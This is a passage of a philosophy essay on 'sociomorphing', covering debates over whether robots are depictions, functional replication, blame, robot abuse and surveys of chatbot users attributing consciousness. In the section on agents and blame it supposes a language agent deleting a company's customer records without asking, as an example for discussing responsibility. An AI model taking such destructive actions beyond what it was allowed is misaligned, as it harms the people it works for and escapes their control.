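Clark and Fischer published their model with about thirty commentaries, including one by Seibt. She calls it a major advance and thinks it describes one phase of sociomorphing well, but she rejects the claim that people experience robots "always and only" as depictions. She argues that research on the early, preconscious stages of social perception counts against this claim, because a robot's movements trigger many of the same mechanisms as a person's. She sees no reason to suppose that at these stages people process a human movement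 as social and a robot's as a depiction of something social.

She also suspects that the model seems plausible because of its examples. Clark and Fischer write about Aibo (Sony's robot dog), Smooth and Asimo, which simulate demanding social capacities rather poorly, and she thinks poor simulation leads people to look for the character behind the prop. She prefers to judge each action separately, so she counts Asimo's bow as depicted and its pointing as real. Clark and Fischer had used Magritte's painting of a pipe, captioned "This is not a pipe", to support the principle that a depiction is not what it depicts. Seibt answers that a three-dimensional pipe in imitation wood is a pipe, though a limited one, unless somebody puts it in a museum.

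Her last objection, that a social interaction can't be partly actual and partly fictional, recalls her 2017 argument about pretended promises, which she illustrated with an example from the theatre. When Romeo promises Juliet that he will return the next night, the actor commits himself to nothing beyond playing Romeo. Only Romeo can keep or break the promise, and only inside the play. If robot users were in the same position, nothing they did with a robot would count outside the fiction, yet people do act on what robots tell them. Clark and Fischer themselves describe a concierge robot that failed to understand a woman's request to "powder my nose". It asked her to rephrase, and when she asked for the bathroom, it directed her to aisle 13, a real place she could walk to.

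This objection seems too strong. An actress playing Snow White at Disneyland can give a child true directions to the toilets without dropping the part. Seibt could reply that a real employee is giving the answer, but Clark and Fischer can accept this too. They say that people regard most social robots as "rep-agents", which act on somebody else's authority as a shop assistant acts for a bakery, and Seibt borrows the term for her rescue robot. Both sides can therefore agree that directions and commands are real and that an organisation is responsible for them. That leaves greetings, toasts and small talk for pretence to explain.

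In *On depicting social agents*, their reply to commentators, Clark and Fischer (2023) accept that people have fast, involuntary responses to robots but deny that this hurts their model. Cinema audiences feel their stomachs rise when the camera flies over a mountain ridge, and a film is clearly a depiction. That is a good answer to Seibt's point about early perception, since a film of someone waving presumably sets off social perception too. But it doesn't cover everything she had in mind, because a robot that keeps its distance is adjusting to the person in front of it, which a film doesn't do.

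They say less about the rest. They think eight commentaries, including Seibt's, belittle robots as "mere depictions" and so overlook how absorbing a depiction can be. But the sentence they quote from Seibt doesn't contain the word "mere". In it, she questions whether robots are depictions in every case. They don't answer that question, and they don't address Asimo's pointing or the divide between actual and fictional.

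They define a genuine social agent as "a living being that is able to interact socially with humans". This definition would settle the matter in their favour, since no robot can meet it, and they add that robots will remain depictions however humanlike they become. Seibt denies that social capacities need a living or conscious owner, so on this point the two sides disagree about what "social" should mean, and no experiment on users will settle that.

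At a crossing, a pedestrian tries to predict what a driverless car will do, and the car's software predicts what the pedestrian will do. Clark and Fischer say this isn't a social interaction, because the two don't communicate. Seibt would probably count it as a basic kind of coordination, like a hospital robot slowing down for a nurse. Clark and Fischer's view is hard to sustain, because their own list of communicative acts includes where an agent places its body. A car that brakes early enough for the pedestrian to notice comes close to that.

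Experiments could still test part of the dispute by studying people who don't play along with a robot's character. When Aibo greeted participants in one of Fischer's experiments, one of them ignored the character, paused for two seconds and said "Go straight." If pretence makes people social with robots, someone like him should treat Aibo as he would a vending machine. If Seibt is right about the low-level capacities, he should still give it space, wait for it to finish and follow its turns of the head about as much as the participants who said hello. If he does, an experimenter would next have to change Aibo's actual responsiveness while keeping its appearance fixed, to find out whether he was responding to a capacity or only to a cue.

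## What does sociomorphing imply about the minds, agency and moral status of AI systems?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his day every evening and calls it his friend. A researcher might ask what he attributes to the chatbot, what social capacities it has, and whether it is conscious or can be wronged. Sociomorphing bears on the first two questions. The loose definition concerns only what he attributes to the chatbot, while the strict definition also requires the chatbot to have the capacity he perceives.

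Neither definition implies anything about consciousness. Seibt holds that a robot can keep its distance and take turns without being conscious. If she is right, the fact that a robot does these things can't show whether it is conscious.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Zebrowski and McGraw quote Hakli's suggestion that if people think of their dealings with robots as social, this is "*prima facie* evidence" that the dealings are social. Such evidence can mislead, as it does with the woman in the care home, who thinks a loudspeaker and a timer can sense her heartbeat. The question about consciousness also contains two separate questions. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes consciousness, having any subjective experience, from sentience, having experiences that feel good or bad. A being that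 saw a white wall and felt nothing about it would be conscious but not sentient. Philosophers commonly think sentience, rather than consciousness alone, is sufficient for moral status.

### Machines that might one day think

Zebrowski and McGraw want to use sociomorphing in work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. They think researchers in this field have treated the mind as private and internal, and social life as secondary. They start instead from participatory sense-making, a theory by Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo which holds that some thinking happens in the interaction between people rather than in either person's head.

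The standard example is two people who meet in a corridor, step aside in the same direction, and then do it again. Neither wants this, but the interaction keeps itself going. In an experiment by Reed and colleagues, participants moved a handle to bring a mark onto a target, alone or physically linked to a partner. Pairs were faster, even though partners pushed against each other and many thought their partner was getting in the way.

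De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory requires the participants to be autonomous. They call a system autonomous if its processes sustain one another and could fail, as an organism's processes do if it stops eating, whereas roboticists use the word for a machine that works without supervision. A system that is autonomous in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's sense has needs, so things can matter to it. Bickhard denies that present-day robots are social for a similar reason. Di Paolo has suggested that a robot without a metabolism might still qualify if it has a "way of life" made up of habits that it has to maintain.

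Zebrowski and McGraw use sociomorphing to describe cases between an organism and a mere tool. They discuss Japanese families who held funerals for Aibo robot dogs that nobody could repair any more. One owner said, "It wasn't just a robot, because we had to raise it." Zebrowski and McGraw think the owners treated Aibo as a partner with capacities of its own, rather than as a substitute dog or baby. They accept that no robot, including Aibo, is yet autonomous in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's sense, but they think degrees of autonomy may be emerging.

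Zebrowski and McGraw drop Seibt's talk of simulation because it suits robots built for fairly superficial social exchanges. Calling everything a potentially thinking machine does a simulation would prejudge whether it thinks. But in OASIS the scale of simulation supplies many of the gradations they want. They can still use the levels of coordination, but these measure how demanding a capacity is, not how autonomous the system that has it is. Finding out how autonomous a machine is requires studying the machine itself. A family's funeral for its Aibo, for example, is good evidence of their attachment but poor evidence that the robot maintains itself. Zebrowski and McGraw also say that participatory sense-making can occur when people don't notice that another agent is involved, and then they have no perception of the partner to grade.

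### Is a perfect replica still a simulation?

OASIS classifies even functional replication, the closest resemblance to a human process, as simulation. But functionalists think that having a capacity is just having something that does its job. They would say that a reception robot has recognised a visitor if it matches her face to a record of her last visit and acts on it, just as we say that a calculator adds, not that it only simulates addition.

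Seibt can answer that human recognition involves more than its function, such as a conscious feeling of familiarity. But in a note to her 2017 chapter, she says she relies on an intuitive distinction between the functional and non-functional parts of a process, which is hard to state precisely within a naturalist philosophy, where even felt qualities are in some sense functional. Her own philosophy makes this harder still because it identifies processes by what they do, so she has to explain what a replica lacks if it does everything the original does.

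Whether a robot has a social capacity or only simulates it probably depends on the capacity. A robot that keeps its distance from people or matches a face to a name seems to lack nothing that those capacities require. But a promise needs somebody who can be held to it, and grief that nobody feels hardly counts as grief. Seibt's rule that a replica is always a simulation therefore looks too strict for keeping one's distance or matching faces to names, while a general functionalist rule looks too generous for promising and grieving.

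By 2026, developers were running language models as agents that plan, divide work among themselves and check one another's results. Because the top level of OASIS requires conscious joint planning, a team of these agents can realise it only if its members are conscious. A functionalist would drop that requirement and look at how the team works. If an experimenter stopped one agent halfway through its part, and the others noticed, revised the plan and took over the work, this would be good evidence of teamwork in the functionalist's sense, but it would leave the question of the agents' consciousness as open as before. Seibt left room for something like this in 2017, when she allowed that future robots might conceivably replicate the function of intending.

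*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) offers a related reason to distinguish social ability from consciousness. The study includes questions asking language models to rate themselves from 0 to 10 on consciousness, sentience and agency, and it finds that such self-descriptions can be separated from the ability to reason about other minds. In any case, a model's self-rating is weak evidence about its consciousness.

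The 2022 generalisation that robots simulate higher-level actions less well than lower-level ones fails for language agents. They plan and explain well, but they have no body, so they cannot keep a physical distance from someone, and in a chat window the software's input box determines whose turn it is. This matters for strict sociomorphing because the capacities that people correctly perceive in a robot are mostly low-level ones, which a chatbot largely lacks. If someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is perceiving something real, it must be a more demanding capacity, such as taking account of what they said earlier. They may be right about a good deal if functionally replicating a capacity amounts to having it, but they have very little to sociomorph if it is mere simulation.

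### From movement to text

He also has to perceive the capacity, and Seibt's account of perception starts with movement. In a lecture recorded by Bielefeld University, she said that people accept robots as social largely because of how they move, whatever their shape. Movement triggers basic mechanisms such as following another's gaze, and people then ascribe beliefs and intentions. A chatbot produces only text, and according to *LLMorphism* (2026), people have traditionally treated fluent, meaningful language as evidence of a human mind. Text therefore seems more likely than movement to make people anthropomorphize. Zebrowski and McGraw think the difference between people and robots is most obvious in language, since "I love you" means something very different when a robot says it.

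However, people need surprisingly little to detect a partner. Zebrowski and McGraw describe an experiment by Auvray and colleagues in which two participants explored a line on a computer screen and could sense each other only by touch. Each felt a signal when crossing the other's position, a fixed object, or a lure that shadowed the other person. They still found each other more often than not. When two people cross, both feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting, which doesn't happen with a lure.

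Participants in the experiment detected each other through responsiveness, and a written conversation has plenty of it. Readers also often notice annoyance in a message without having to work it out, so direct perception through text seems possible. But the experiment worked because both people were searching for each other, and a chatbot that only answers doesn't search for its user. The experiment also showed only that participants could tell that somebody was there. To sociomorph a chatbot, users would have to perceive what sort of partner it is, and fluent prose gives few hints that the writer isn't human.

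### Agents and blame

In her 2017 chapter, Seibt deliberately uses "agent" broadly to cover both conscious living things that act on intentions and anything else, living or not, that causes events resembling actions. A language agent that deletes a company's customer records is an agent in this sense. This usage lets us describe what the software did without implying that it meant to, but leaves open who is responsible for the loss.

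Seibt thinks that assigning responsibility requires distinguishing the points of view of the user, the designer, an outside observer and the community whose norms apply. For example, a company may have expected its software to ask before deleting anything, while the developer designed it to proceed unless told to stop. Comparing their views shows where the misunderstanding arose, but deciding which of them was at fault requires a theory of responsibility.

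Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, worry that people apply their habits of blaming one another, including unfair ones, to robots. In one study they cite, men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did, and preferred apologetic assistants with a female voice. In another, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but disliked female robots that did the same. Other research suggests that people's experiences with robots affect how they deal with other people, so these biases may also affect how people treat women. Stedtler and Leventi also discuss the philosopher Babushkina, who thinks robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best". She considers blaming a robot scapegoating, because it draws attention away from the people who are responsible.

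Stedtler and Leventi propose designing for sociomorphing as a possible solution. A robot that is clearly not human but can still make social contact would give people less reason to apply stereotypes about women or servants. That is plausible, although the evidence they report on robot gender is mixed. It is less plausible that such a design would stop people from blaming the robot. They cite a study by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when the researchers portrayed it as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when they didn't. Even a box on wheels could therefore draw blame away from its manufacturer if it seemed to make its own decisions.

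### Using a robot and abusing it

Formanek (2025), in *Is It Wrong to Kick Kickable?*, uses sociomorphing to distinguish the everyday use of a robot from its abuse. Ethicists tend to discuss violent scenes, such as someone kicking a robot, and assume that the kick is mistreatment. Formanek objects that robots come with new mixtures of affordances, the actions a thing makes possible for somebody. A robot ball, for example, might roll up to children and greet them, yet be made for kicking. A child who kicks it is playing with it as intended, while one who pulls out its sensors is not. Formanek adds in a talk abstract, *Robotics Affordance Mixtures and the ‘Kickable’ Challenge to Anthropomorphism*, that people perceive such robots directly and needn't see them as stand-ins for people or animals.

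Sociomorphing challenges indirect accounts of moral standing. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery explains that some ethicists adapt a Kantian argument about animals. They say that even if nobody can wrong a robot, we have strong reason to treat some robots as if they had moral status, because cruelty to humanlike or animal-like machines may affect how people behave elsewhere. Coeckelbergh has described a version based on character, in which habitually mistreating a robot is a vice. But if a child sees a robotic ball as a toy that says hello, kicking it need not be practice in cruelty. It might still make her rougher with other things that greet her, and only a study of children could show whether it does.

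Affordances alone can't separate use from abuse, though, since a dog can physically be kicked too. Formanek might reply that the ball is made to be kicked, but breeding dogs to be kicked wouldn't make kicking them acceptable. The relevant difference is that kicking hurts the dog and not the ball. Formanek's distinction therefore presupposes an answer to whether the robot can be wronged.

On the relational accounts of Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel, moral standing arises in the encounter. This reverses the usual order, in which people find out what a thing is and then decide what they owe it. Gunkel writes that others confront us and oblige us to respond "even before we know anything at all about them". If this is right, a description of how someone experiences a robot would have moral consequences, but only because the relational theory links experience to moral standing.

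In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, written in Seibt's research unit at Aarhus, Quick (2022) develops a similar view. Quick argues that feelings for a robot are genuine whatever is happening inside it, and denies that sympathy for a robot is a "sentimental mistake". Quick also argues that people experience a robot as an "experiencing Other" when its actions seem intentional, and that anything they experience this way is due at least minimal moral consideration. Disregarding it would be brutality, which the philosopher Max Scheler defined as ignoring another's experience after sensing it.

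The problem with this argument is that two people may experience the same robot differently. Quick accepts that someone who truly sees it as a mere object may treat it as one. The same rule would excuse someone who sees another human being as a log of wood, but Quick condemns that as dehumanization. Both onlookers see a mere object, and the difference seems to be that the human being really does have experiences. The argument therefore has to address whether the robot has experiences too, which is the question it was meant to avoid.

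### Seibt's warnings

Seibt is much more worried than Quick about such responses. In the Bielefeld University lecture, she said that simulated emotion makes interactions smoother but also leads people to feel obligations towards robots and to grant them something like rights. She showed a picture from an experiment by Peter Kahn of a boy who had just lied to a person to protect a robot. She also sees a political danger. She argued that Western democracies inherited from the Enlightenment the idea that reason, consciousness, feeling and free will belong together and that only humans have them. In her view, each person's authority to vote and to judge what is right rests on this package, and engineers are now building parts of it into machines.

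She charges whole societies, as well as individual users, with sentimentalism. A society is sentimental when it keeps saying that robots understand or experience things. It also has to decide whether to step in when somebody is deluded about a machine. Companies encourage the habit. Peters points out that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also emphasise that such language affects how human an AI system seems.

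Making machines look less human may not stop people from reading too much into them or feeling moral concern for them. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) analyzes 1,395 stories in which 465 people described how humans might treat robots morally or immorally. Signs that the writers saw the robot as a moral patient were about as common for machine-like robots as for humanlike and animal-like ones. This suggests that moral concern for robots doesn't depend on a human shape, which is what Seibt's theory would lead us to expect.

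### What chatbot users attribute

Many people now have relationships with chatbots that they describe in social terms. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of adult American internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models. In its survey of 1,000 such users, 31% called their chatbot a friend and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than that. In *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026), McStay and Bakir surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, and most said that the companions understand.

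People also attribute experience to chatbots. Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 people in 2024, and 67% credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness, according to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the same result as a majority granting "some possibility" of consciousness. This is a weaker claim, because someone can think there is a one-in-twenty chance that ChatGPT is conscious without thinking it is slightly conscious. The same paper notes that people attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

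Peters lists ten attitudes that might lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious. A respondent may sincerely believe it, but may also be giving the answer that seems expected, showing loyalty to an online community, playing along in imagination or treating the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side. Denials can also mislead, as when a user who sincerely denies that a chatbot is conscious feels guilty after insulting it.

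Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, so if even some of the answers are sincere, they count against the idea that users mostly perceive what is there. Much of this attribution may well be ordinary anthropomorphizing. One user told the Imagining the Digital Future Center, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." But attributing experience to something doesn't always mean attributing human experience, since dogs have experiences too. The 15% who find the relationship "more complicated" might have a non-human partner in mind, or might be unsure. A better survey would ask users what they think their chatbot fails to understand about them. A user who says it follows her arguments but has no idea what being tired is like has noticed that she isn't talking to a person.
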